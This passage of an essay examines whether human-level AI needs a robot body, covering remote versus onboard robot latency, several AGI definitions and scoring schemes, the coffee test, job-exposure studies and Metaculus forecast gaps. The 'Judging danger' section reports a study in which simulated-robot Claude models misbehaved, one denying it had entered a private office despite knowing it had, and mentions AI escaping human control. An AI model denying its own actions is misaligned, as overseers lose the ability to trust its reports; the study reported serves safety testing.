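Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model ran partly in a data centre and partly on the robot (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). The data-centre part interpreted the camera images, and engineers cut its response time from several seconds to less than 160 milliseconds. A smaller program on the robot turned the results into movements and compensated for some of the delay. The whole process, from image to movement, took about 250 milliseconds, slightly longer than a person takes to react to a light.

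The robot nevertheless received 50 movement commands a second because each decision produced a batch of them. At that rate, it needs at least 13 queued commands to keep moving for 250 milliseconds. The high rate makes the motion smooth but does not help the robot detect changes sooner.

A computer inside the robot is not necessarily faster than a distant one. Jiang and colleagues calculated the time from image to movement for π0 in several arrangements.

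| Where the program runs | Connection | Time from image to movement |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot | none | 53 ms |
| Server nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| Server nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| Data centre | wired, fast | 23 ms |
| Data centre | 4G, slow | 273 ms |

The robot's own chip has to be small and use little power, so it takes much longer than a data-centre chip to run the same program. For a program six times the size of π0, the robot's chip would need nearly half a second, while a data-centre chip would need 25 milliseconds. Even with the slow connection, the distant computer would reply first, because its faster computing would save more time than the signals take. These figures are calculated, not measured, but the differences are large enough that the conclusion would hold even if they were considerably off.

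Developers have nonetheless worked hard on models that run entirely on the robot. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one in June of that year for uses where delay matters or the connection is unreliable, and its successor followed in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind, the newer version is competitive with larger models on the kinds of task it was trained for, but is more limited on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints. The full Gemini Robotics 2 can control a five-fingered hand that moves in 22 different ways, and Parada reports that it can tie knots and seal a plastic bag. Controlling skilful hands therefore seems to require the larger model, which is harder to fit on a robot, although it also requires some of the quickest reactions.

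A third model in the same family, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks that last several minutes and checks whether each step has worked. A quarter-second delay hardly matters to a plan of that length, so planning is the easiest part to move to a data centre. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a further version with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

Factories can also move the computer closer to the robots. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes proposals for a single local server that runs the models for many robots. The robots' "brain" would still be outside their bodies, but it would be a few hundred metres of cable away, a distance light crosses in a couple of microseconds.

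### Planning ahead to hide the delay

A robot that receives its commands in batches can stop and wait after each one. If nothing else is moving, the waiting mainly slows the robot down. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a test in which a robot arm picked up a cup in batches of 25 small movements, made at 20 a second, with a wait after each batch. As the wait grew from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, the arm's average pace fell from 17.7 to 5.0 movements a second.

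Delay lowers a robot's success rate more when the target is moving. In *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), simulated robot arms had to drop a package into a moving basket, put a bowl on a moving plate, take a bowl from a moving cabinet and open the cabinet's drawer. A target moving at 10 centimetres a second travels only one centimetre during a 100-millisecond delay, yet that delay reduced the success rate from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent on one task and from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent on another.

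Wen and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. The robot acted on old images, which mattered most in tasks that demanded precision, and it paused while it waited, which spoiled tasks that required continuous motion. The computer can avoid the pauses by working out the next batch while the robot carries out the current one. It can also start again as soon as it finishes, so that newer images replace older ones more often.

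Suppose the delay is 100 milliseconds, each movement takes 50 milliseconds, and the robot makes five movements before it stops and waits. On average, it acts on an image 200 milliseconds old. If the computer plans continuously instead, the average falls to 125 milliseconds, but the robot has to send a request every 100 milliseconds instead of every 350. The reduction in average image age shrinks as the delay grows and disappears at 250 milliseconds.

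Continuous planning cannot make an individual reply arrive sooner. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, over a 4G connection to a distant data centre, it would raise the number of decisions from about 4 to 50 a second, but each would still arrive 273 milliseconds after the camera took the picture. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) likewise warns that the cloud's output describes an earlier scene, which may differ from the one in which the robot acts.

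The losses that Wen and colleagues measured may overstate the problem. The main program versions they tested performed almost perfectly with stationary objects, and a program with more practice at moving ones might learn to aim ahead. Animals can learn to allow for a delay. Clark describes a 2003 experiment in which a monkey moved a cursor through electrodes in its brain. When researchers routed the signals through a robot arm, which added 60 to 90 milliseconds, the monkey's control became much worse, but it was fluent again after two days of practice. That delay was fairly steady, though, while a mobile network's delay can change from moment to moment.

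A long delay also favours prediction over constant adjustment. Clark explains that baseball players seem to catch a high ball by running so that it appears to move in a straight line, adjusting as they go, rather than by working out where it will land. This is the close connection between body and world that Haugeland had in mind, and it depends on constantly updated information. With a long delay, a computer would do better to calculate the landing point, because a good prediction stays useful while the signal travels. That should work for a ball, whose path follows simple laws, but less well for a toddler running through the kitchen.

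### Lost connections and missing touch

Even on a slow link, a remote supercomputer can satisfy the comparison claim if its robot handles the fastest responses itself. Distance does not support the learning claim either, because a computer can gather experience through a robot in another city, or through a hundred robots at once. Defenders of the constitution claim who accept that a brain has a body at the other end of a metre of nerve need a reason to deny that a computer has one at the other end of a cable. Winfield's reason would be that designers must develop body and mind together, but designers can do that even when a cable connects the two.

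But a cable or radio link can fail and cut off the whole body at once, as happened under Tulsa. A connection that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for nearly a minute and a half a day. In Wen and colleagues' stop-and-wait tests, the robot held its position while it had no new commands. That is safe for an arm at a table but not for a humanoid halfway down a flight of stairs. A model on the robot can take over if it is good enough to get the robot safely to the bottom. The agent then suddenly becomes less capable, which has no close equivalent in a healthy person.

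Lost connections are also a problem for the constitution claim. If a system is intelligent only while it has a body, a supercomputer in the middle of a proof would stop being intelligent when its robot's radio failed, and would stay that way until someone repaired the radio, even if the proof continued throughout. Defenders can avoid this by saying that having had a body in the past is enough. But then a computer that once controlled a robot and now only proves theorems would count as intelligent, and this is the kind of machine they wanted to exclude.

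The lack of touch is a more lasting gap. Google DeepMind lists text, images and the robot's sense of its own joints as the inputs to its onboard model, and recommends leaving balance and force control to separate low-level controllers. Even a perfect link would not give such a model a sense of touch, because the link can carry only what the robot's sensors detect, and the model can use only the kinds of signal it has learned from.

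The signals could arrive by an artificial route. Clark mentions a glove for people who have lost the feeling in their hands through leprosy. Its sensors send signals to a disc on the forehead, and the wearer soon reports feeling touch at the fingertips. A remote computer could presumably learn to use touch data from a robot's hand too, though the hand itself might have to make the quickest corrections to its grip.

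The objection that a remote supercomputer lacks a human's sensorimotor equipment is therefore still correct for most machines that exist in late 2026. But it would apply equally if the computer were inside the robot.

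## Current definitions that leave the body out, and those that keep it

Most current definitions of human-level AI don't require a robot, so a robot's missing sense of touch doesn't matter under them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed definitions. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and it scores AI systems out of 100.

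### Ten abilities at ten points each

The scoring is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed it over decades by giving people many tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. The theory sorts abilities into broad kinds, such as reasoning, each of which covers many narrow skills. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points, and described tasks for each. An AI that earns all 100 points counts as an AGI. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

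| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and an appointment | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
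| Storing long-term memories | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a picture of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues give no points for movement or touch in their definition because they are interested in what the mind can do, not in "the quality of its actuators or sensors". (Actuators are parts that produce movement, such as motors.) They list the missing movement skills among the definition's limitations.

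### Why sight counts and touch does not

The test depends on sensors more than this explanation suggests. Sight and hearing are worth 20 points, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory are for remembering sounds, pictures or combinations of them. A system that handled only text would therefore lose about 28 points, however well it reasoned. The version of GPT-4 in the table scored zero for sight and hearing because it could not take in or produce images or sound. Three of the points for hearing depend on how natural the AI's voice is and how smoothly it holds a conversation.

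Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, would also have lost most of the 20 points. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the test for machines, not people, but if a score measures the mind and not its sensors, it shouldn't fall when someone loses her sight.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that seeing happens mostly in the brain, which interprets the patterns of light the eye supplies. That is a reasonable defence of awarding points for vision, but the brain also interprets signals from the fingertips, as when someone finds her keys by feel at the bottom of a bag. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) report in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that the theory's 16 broad abilities include touch, smell, awareness of movement and motor skill, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. The theory therefore gives no reason to keep sight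 and leave out touch. The reason may have been practical, since chatbots already accept pictures and few have hands that could be tested for touch.

A more consistent rule would count only abilities that don't depend on a particular sense. Mathematics would count, because a proof is the same in print, in Braille or read aloud, but recognising a face in a photograph would not. This rule would exclude sight and hearing along with touch, so a machine that handled only text could take the whole test.

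The opposite remedy is to put the missing abilities back. If touch and movement together became an eleventh ability with the same weight as the others, and GPT-5 scored zero on it, its total would fall from 57 to 52 per cent. Adding all six missing abilities on the same terms would lower it to 36 per cent. An AGI needs full marks, so giving movement any weight at all would exclude every machine without a body.

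Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, arguing that abilities that support many others should count for more. He keeps the same ten abilities, so touch and movement get no weight. His example weights give 14 per cent to reasoning, 8 each to sight and hearing, and 6 to speed. With those weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to about 64 per cent. This is odd because Reynolds's main complaint is that a system that can't store new memories lacks something essential, yet his weights reduce the share for storing them from 10 per cent to 7.

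His other proposal, which would reveal that weakness, is to repeat the tests after a delay without letting the system consult its earlier conversation. A model might score 70 per cent on reasoning problems today and 30 per cent on similar ones tomorrow, and he thinks the second score is a better measure of its intelligence.

### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, addressed the body two years before Hendrycks and colleagues did. It compared nine earlier definitions and proposed six principles for a better one. One is that a definition should cover cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones. Morris and colleagues argued that physical skills make a system more general but that AGI doesn't require them. They also accepted that a machine might need a body to learn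 some things about the world, a cautious form of the learning claim.

They pointed out that most definitions already focused on cognitive tasks and that robots seemed to lag behind other AI. Neither observation is a good reason to leave physical tasks out. If machines are bad at something most people can do, that could equally be a reason to test it.

Morris and colleagues rank systems by comparing them with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as half of those adults on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" system matches the top 10 per cent, an "Exceptional" system matches the top 1 per cent, and a "Superhuman" system does better than everyone. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT below all of these, at "Emerging", which means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

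In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), which divides the mind into ten faculties: perception, generating outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social understanding. Examiners would give the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. An AI that beat the median person on all ten would match at least half the sample, but one that lagged behind people on any faculty would fall short of human generality.

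Burnell and colleagues partly include the body. The abilities they list under generation include motor control, which they define as "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators". They leave touch, smell and temperature out of the detailed list because nobody knows how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour, though they expect them to help a system that cooks. They treat speed as only partly mental because it also depends on hardware and the network. On that view, a slow network connection would make a remote supercomputer less useful but not necessarily less intelligent.

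How much motor control matters will depend on scoring rules that Burnell and colleagues have not set. A machine that writes and speaks superbly could do well without a robot if examiners average the results for generation, but not if they require it to match people on every ability in the list. The tests were also unfinished when Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build them.

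Burnell and colleagues want examiners to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give people the same tools. If a data centre comes with a robot, examiners would test the two together. This avoids having to decide where the mind ends, but they acknowledge the awkward consequence that a person with a calculator would count as more intelligent than the same person without one.

### Definitions based on work

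OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and doesn't mention bodies. Whether a machine needs a body to qualify depends on how much of the economy's value comes from physical work. If the share were 40 per cent, a machine without a body would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of everything else. If it were over half, no such machine could qualify. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company did not mean to include robots. But the closure is evidence about OpenAI's plans at the time, and the charter's wording can still be read either way.

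METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explicitly limits its definition to non-physical work. METR's *AGI* uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all such work and do it as well as an expert, including complex projects that take months. METR treats robots that could do virtually all physical tasks as a possible later development, especially if AI speeds up robotics research.

Anthropic's mission, as Morris and colleagues quoted it in 2023, refers to "transformative AI", which METR explains as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a definition depends on effects, so it neither requires nor excludes a body. Some effects are poor evidence of intelligence, though. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered calling an AI an AGI once it can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone generates billions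 but is not generally intelligent.

### Making coffee in a stranger's house

In 2007 Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, predicted that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, and his colleagues turned this into a test in 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* quotes their version, in which a robot has to enter an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee. Goertzel also suggested a test in which a robot would enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree.

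The coffee test requires both knowing what to do and being able to do it. The December 2025 LessWrong post *can claude teach me to make coffee* separated the two by having a person carry out instructions from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The post reports three mistakes that the model could not recover from without help. An experienced person would have needed about seven minutes for the task, so the model made one serious mistake for every 2.3 minutes of human work. If mistakes occurred at random at that rate, the model would complete the task without one only about 5 per cent of the time.

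One attempt with an outdated model is weak evidence about current systems. But it does show that the coffee test can reveal a problem with the mind, since the person's hands worked well.

Much of the student test looks easier for current AI than the coffee test, though MIRI thought it was probably harder. GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam in 2023, and a distance-learning law degree would require little more than reading and writing. A nursing degree would be much harder, because students have to learn to treat patients. Requiring a robot to attend law school in person would also test its ability to move around a campus, which has little to do with law.

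A robot might also pass the coffee test without being very general. MIRI gives the example of Google's self-driving car, which would have looked like a sign of general intelligence in the 1960s. Google made the problem easier by mapping roads in great detail beforehand. A company could similarly train a robot on thousands of American kitchens and teach it nothing else.

### Physical AGI

A definition published in October 2026 deals with this problem better. In *Physical AI* (2026), a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory describes "Physical AGI" as a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action, and that solves unfamiliar real-world problems in many fields about as well as capable humans. The team assesses such a system along four dimensions:

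- Breadth is the range of tasks, objects, places and robot bodies that the system can handle.
- Depth is how well it performs within that range, including how reliably it works and whether it recovers from mistakes.
- Plasticity is how much time, practice, help and risk it needs to learn something new.
- Continuity is whether what it learns lasts and remains useful later.

For a robot that makes coffee, breadth might mean how many kinds of kitchen it can work in, and depth might mean how often it succeeds without spilling. Plasticity would be the number of attempts it needs to master an unfamiliar machine, and continuity would be whether it can still use that machine a month later.

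The team doesn't accept a long list of skills as proof of generality. It counts any demonstration or adjustment that people provide for a new task among the resources used to learn it. This would expose a robot that had only rehearsed in thousands of kitchens, because it would need new data or a redesign for a new kind of task. The team also points out that a task may be new to the examiner but not to the robot, so success doesn't always mean the robot has learned anything.

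Physical AGI is a separate goal with its own name, so a machine that falls short of it can still meet a definition based on cognitive tasks. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) goes further and presents "physicality" as "the key to genuine autonomous intelligence". The survey describes robots that help in homes, hospitals and warehouses. These robots show that a body is useful, but they are not evidence that intelligence requires one.

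### Does AGI have to be convincing?

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), two researchers in Singapore, argued directly for a body in their symposium paper *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. They noted that no agreed test of AGI exists, so a machine counts as one only when enough leading researchers are convinced. Few were convinced when computers beat people at chess and passed professional exams. Tan and Jaiswal thought that even a good score on written tests of common sense would leave many doubtful. They concluded that most discerning researchers would remain unconvinced until an AI had successfully operated a robot for a long time in real, uncontrolled situations.

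This prediction about what people will believe may be right, but it doesn't establish that the robot is necessary for intelligence. Chess and exams may have failed to convince anyone because they covered too little of mental life, and a broader set of mental tasks could convince people without a robot.

Their other argument is that planning depends on physical facts. To send a robot across a building, a planner has to know whether the robot fits under the doorways and whether the floor can bear its weight. But an architect can work out both from drawings, without visiting the building.

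Tan and Jaiswal also address the objection that AGI could be defined as high-level learning, planning and reasoning, with movement and obstacle avoidance left to robotics. They reply that the same argument would let people remove vision and language until only abstract reasoning remained, and that early AI researchers went wrong by studying such abstractions.

The reply works well against Hendrycks and colleagues, who keep vision and discard touch without a principle for treating them differently. It works less well against a definition that counts any ability that remains when the equipment changes. That definition would exclude vision but include language, because people can use language through their ears, eyes or fingertips. The history also supports Tan and Jaiswal less than it did in 2023, because language models learned to reason about many everyday situations from text and pictures,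 without the bodies that Tan and Jaiswal expected them to need.

### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 change

In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 3 December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks robots had begun to master. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) observes that nearly all the visible progress in AI is in work that can be done inside a computer, and that the public can try ChatGPT but has no comparable robot to try.

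These systems closely resemble the imaginary data centre that proves theorems but cannot clear a table, so they are a good test of the definitions.

| Definition | Does it require a body? | What the proofs add |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, but it requires sight and hearing | Nothing, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics |
| Morris and colleagues | No | An outstanding result in one field, when the standard is most cognitive tasks |
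| Burnell and colleagues | Possibly, depending on how examiners score motor control | Strong evidence about reasoning and problem solving |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on the share of physical work | Little, since few people earn a living by proving theorems |
| METR | No | Evidence of expert work in one profession |
| Coffee test | Yes | Nothing |
| Robot student | Yes | Help with a mathematics degree |
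| *Physical AI* | Yes | Nothing directly |

Hendrycks and colleagues' mathematics tasks cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-5 earned all 10 points in 2025, so further progress in mathematics can't raise the score, even a historic result such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This limit follows from their aim of describing a well-educated adult, who usually can't prove famous conjectures either.

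In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer system's score would depend heavily on its ability to store long-term memories, where both older models scored zero. A system that started every conversation with no memory of the last one could score at most 90 points, however good it was at mathematics.

The framework by Morris and colleagues is easier to satisfy because it requires success on most cognitive tasks, not all. Models that prove theorems, write software and pass for people in conversation have a good claim to be at least "Competent". Nobody can settle this exactly, because Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks. They wrote that a clear classification would require a standard set of tests.

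None of the definitions that leave out the body treats mathematical genius as enough. A machine can fall short of them because it has a poor memory or can't manage a long project. So someone can doubt that the theorem-proving data centre is human-level without appealing to its lack of a body.

### Predicting effects on jobs

Knowing whether a machine is an AGI does little to help a roofer judge whether her job is safe. Economists and other researchers who study jobs usually look at one task at a time and ask whether it requires physical presence. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used language models to rate how much of each task an AI agent with "no physical body or robotics" could carry out, and to mark the tasks that involve physical presence or handling things. The instructions in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) class a task as unexposed to AI if more than half of it is physical or depends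 on meeting people face to face.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compares the tasks in each occupation with the skills that people have written for AI agents and shared on GitHub, a website for software projects. Computer programmers rank first, with technical writers and management analysts also high, while roofers, tyre builders and oral surgeons rank near the bottom. Programmers may rank first partly because they are the people who use GitHub, but that can't easily explain why oral surgeons, who are highly educated, rank alongside roofers.

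In studies like these, the need for a body is a property of the task, not a requirement for the machine to count as intelligent. This is more useful because most jobs mix physical and non-physical tasks. An oral surgeon also reads scans and writes notes, and an AI could take over some of that without touching a patient. But the predictions will go out of date if robots become good at physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

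Burnell and colleagues agree that tests of mental abilities alone can't predict a system's economic effects. They recommend also trying the system on real work from start to finish.

### Judging danger

A machine doesn't need a body to be dangerous. METR's list of severe risks includes attacks on computer systems, help with developing biological weapons, manipulation of public opinion, and AI that escapes human control. A system could do great harm in all these ways with only text and software, sometimes by persuading or paying people to do any physical work. METR adds that systems less capable than AGI could pose the same risks to a lesser degree.

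Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define dangerous kinds of AI separately. One can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems, and another can create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Either could arrive before an AI scores 100 points, so an official who waited for AGI, with or without a body, before taking precautions could easily be too late.

Giving a model a body creates further dangers that written tests can miss. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied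 having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these figures don't measure how often a robot would do such things in a real home. The comparison between text and robot is still informative, because the models and situations were the same and only the equipment changed. Psychologists gave gibbons a fair test by rearranging the strings to suit their hands. A safety test, however, has to use the equipment the model will actually have, even if that makes the model look less intelligent.

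The problem is becoming more practical because general-purpose models are starting to work with robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that Claude planned a route for a rover on Mars, and that OpenAI's Astra beat leading specialised robot programs at handling objects. A company could therefore take a model that had passed every written safety test and connect it to a robot without changing the model.

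## How a robot requirement changes forecast dates

Forecasts of human-level AI tend to be later when the definition requires a robot. It is hard to say how much later, because the definitions usually differ in other ways too, and different people answer each question. The closest to a direct comparison is a pair of questions on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers.

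### Building a Ferrari and playing an old video game

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a forecasting question about a system that does not have to control a robot. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asks about one that must be able to control a robot well enough to build a model car. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. The median is the date by which the forecasters as a group see an even chance of success.

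The table compares what the two systems have to do.

| | Weakly general system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and language | Work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences (the Winograd Schema Challenge) | Answer 90 per cent of exam questions correctly across many academic subjects |
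| Problem solving | Reach the 75 per cent mark on the SAT, an American university entrance exam | Solve 90 per cent of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Play a classic Atari video game | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the general question, specifies a one-eighth scale Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, as the car and requires only one successful demonstration. The system must also be "a single unified software system" rather than a collection of separate programs for the four tests. It could, for example, describe its progress while it builds the car.

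The robot requirement is less strict than most definitions that involve a body. The system has to be able to build the car "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so it must be able to use a body but doesn't need its own. A remote supercomputer that could operate a robot over a good connection would qualify. It might not have to build anything, because the question also accepts a credible statement from the developers that their system can meet the criteria.

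### Why the robot does not explain the whole gap

The general system's other tests are harder too. Language models have passed for people in fifteen minutes of typed conversation, but a judge with two hours and instructions to ask difficult questions could probably catch more of them. The programming test requires a score of 90 per cent, which even a perfect programmer could not reach if the benchmark contains enough wrong answers.

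A system qualifies only when it has passed every test, so the date depends on the last test it passes. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weakly general tests as already passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Those are three different models and the question requires a single system, but a newer model could presumably pass all three tests. If Mollick was right, the weakly general date had become a forecast of when someone would show a suitable AI playing the Atari game. The gap between that date and the date for assembling a model car is therefore a strange measure of how much a body matters.

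The gap has also changed a great deal, as earlier forecasts on the two questions show.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general | General | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (weakly general), February 2025 (general) | October 2026 | April 2030 | 3.5 years |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | 6.2 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

The Metaculus forecast date for the general system slipped by three and a half years during 2025 and then moved almost all the way back. It was still February 2033 on 20 June 2026, so most of the return took only four months. The date for the weakly general system hardly moved over the year to October 2026, which suggests that forecasters changed their minds about something that only the general system needs.

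Rising expectations for robots are a plausible explanation for the move in the general question's median. In October 2025, forecasters saw a 45 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* showed 74 per cent. A change in the general question's wording is a less likely explanation. An older version also required a score of at least 75 per cent in every academic subject, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that this condition had been removed by February 2026. But the median was still April 2033 then and did not move until months later.

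Other forecasts from October 2025 suggest that the robot was only part of the explanation. Metaculus gave a median of March 2027 for a machine that builds with LEGO as well as a child of kindergarten age, and August 2032 for a reliable household robot for general chores. Assembling a model car from instructions takes finer handling than LEGO but is a much narrower task than running a household. Yet the median for the general system was October 2033, over a year after the household robot. If the forecasters were consistent, they must have expected something besides the car to delay the general system. But they may not have been, because only 53 people had answered the household question, compared with about 1,800 for the general one.

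A proper experiment would randomly assign forecasters to see either the general question as it stands or the same question without the car requirement. The difference between the two groups' medians would measure the effect of the robot requirement.

A Metaculus forecast from mid-November 2026 or later gave a new date of 15 April 2030 for the general system. If the date for the weakly general system had not changed since October, the gap would have shrunk to about two years and seven months. Both gaps are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In October, the middle half of their probability for the general system ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For the weakly general system, it ran from September 2026 to November 2029, so they put a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed. Some of them presumably thought a system already qualified, while others may not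 have updated old forecasts.

### The later of two dates

If a definition of human-level AI has both a cognitive and a physical condition, machines meet it only once they meet both. If they meet the cognitive condition in year C and the physical condition in year P, the robot requirement delays the date by P − C years when P is later than C, and otherwise doesn't change it.

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of meeting the cognitive condition by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance of meeting the physical condition by then. If the two are independent, the chance of meeting both is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 per cent.

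The cognitive and physical conditions may not be independent. The chance that both are met can't exceed 40 per cent, the chance of the physical condition alone. It reaches 40 per cent if the physical condition is never met without the cognitive one. The chance of both is at least 10 per cent, because the cognitive condition has a 30 per cent chance of failing, and those cases can account for at most 30 of the physical condition's 40 percentage points.

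How much a robot requirement changes forecast dates therefore depends on whether progress in thinking brings progress in handling objects. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence thinks it helps a lot. He told Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that models trained on language and images give robots common sense. Such a model can guess what will happen to someone who walks past a sign warning of a slippery floor, which no self-driving car could do in 2009. Investment, faster chips and AI systems that do research would also help both kinds of progress, while a war or strict regulation could delay both.

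Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, gave 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, a reason to expect a looser connection between progress in language and progress in robot hands. A sentence is a single string of words, and English speakers typically use about 20,000 different words. A robot hand with fingers can move in about 20 independent ways at once, so there are far more possible motions than sentences. There are also far fewer recorded examples of motions to learn from. AI could therefore succeed with language while most of the work on robot hands remained to be done.

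Suppose the cognitive condition has a 70 per cent chance of being met and a capable robot has a 40 per cent chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 28 per cent. If meeting the cognitive condition raised the chance of a capable robot to 50 per cent, the chance of both would be 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 per cent. A figure between 28 and 40 per cent is more plausible than one between 10 and 28, because the two kinds of progress seem much more likely to share causes than to block each other.

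Manifold has a real forecast for the physical condition. In December 2025, its question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at 49 per cent. Replacing the 40 per cent with this figure, and keeping 70 per cent for the cognitive condition, gives a 34 per cent chance of meeting both conditions if they are independent, and between 19 and 49 per cent otherwise.

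Adding a condition can also push back the median forecast date. If two independent conditions each have a 50 per cent chance of being met by 2032, the chance that both are met by then is only 25 per cent, so the median date for meeting both must be later than 2032. How much later depends on the shape of the forecasts. If each condition has a median of six years, and the chance of meeting it in any one year stays constant until it is met, the median for meeting both is about 10.6 years away. For four such conditions, it is about 16 years away.

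A long list of requirements therefore leads to a late forecast date, whatever the requirements are. In 2026, the weakly general question had perhaps one requirement left to meet, while the general question may have had two or three. Adding a third written exam to a definition would also delay the forecast date, if the exam were hard enough and its result uncertain.

The robot requirement affects the forecast more as machines become more likely to meet the cognitive condition. If they were certain to meet it by 2030, the chance of meeting the whole definition by then would equal the robot forecast, 40 per cent. If someone thinks the systems proving famous theorems in 2026 have nearly met the cognitive condition but still requires a body, their forecast is now mainly about progress in robotics.

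### Who was answering which question

Experts have often given dates a century apart. For its June 2017 article *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, IEEE Spectrum asked several technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Ray Kurzweil expected computers to match people by 2029. Rodney Brooks said it would take well over 100 years, but he changed the question before answering it. The table compares their answers with those of other experts.

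| Who, and when | What had to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, 2017 | Computers match people in the areas where people were still better | By 2029 |
| Gary Marcus, 2017 | Machines read, and reason about new situations, as fluently as people | 20 to 50 years |
| Robin Hanson, 2017 | Computers become as capable as the brain | About a century if researchers can copy brains into computers, otherwise two to four centuries |
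| Rodney Brooks, 2017 | "Computers/robots" are recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans | Well over 100 years |
| Steve Potter, 2015 | A robot butler convinces people that it is human | Over 100 years |
| Nils Nilsson, early 2010s | AI does around 80 per cent of human jobs as well as people or better | Even chance by 2050 |
| Sergey Levine, 2025 | Robots run a household by themselves | About five years |

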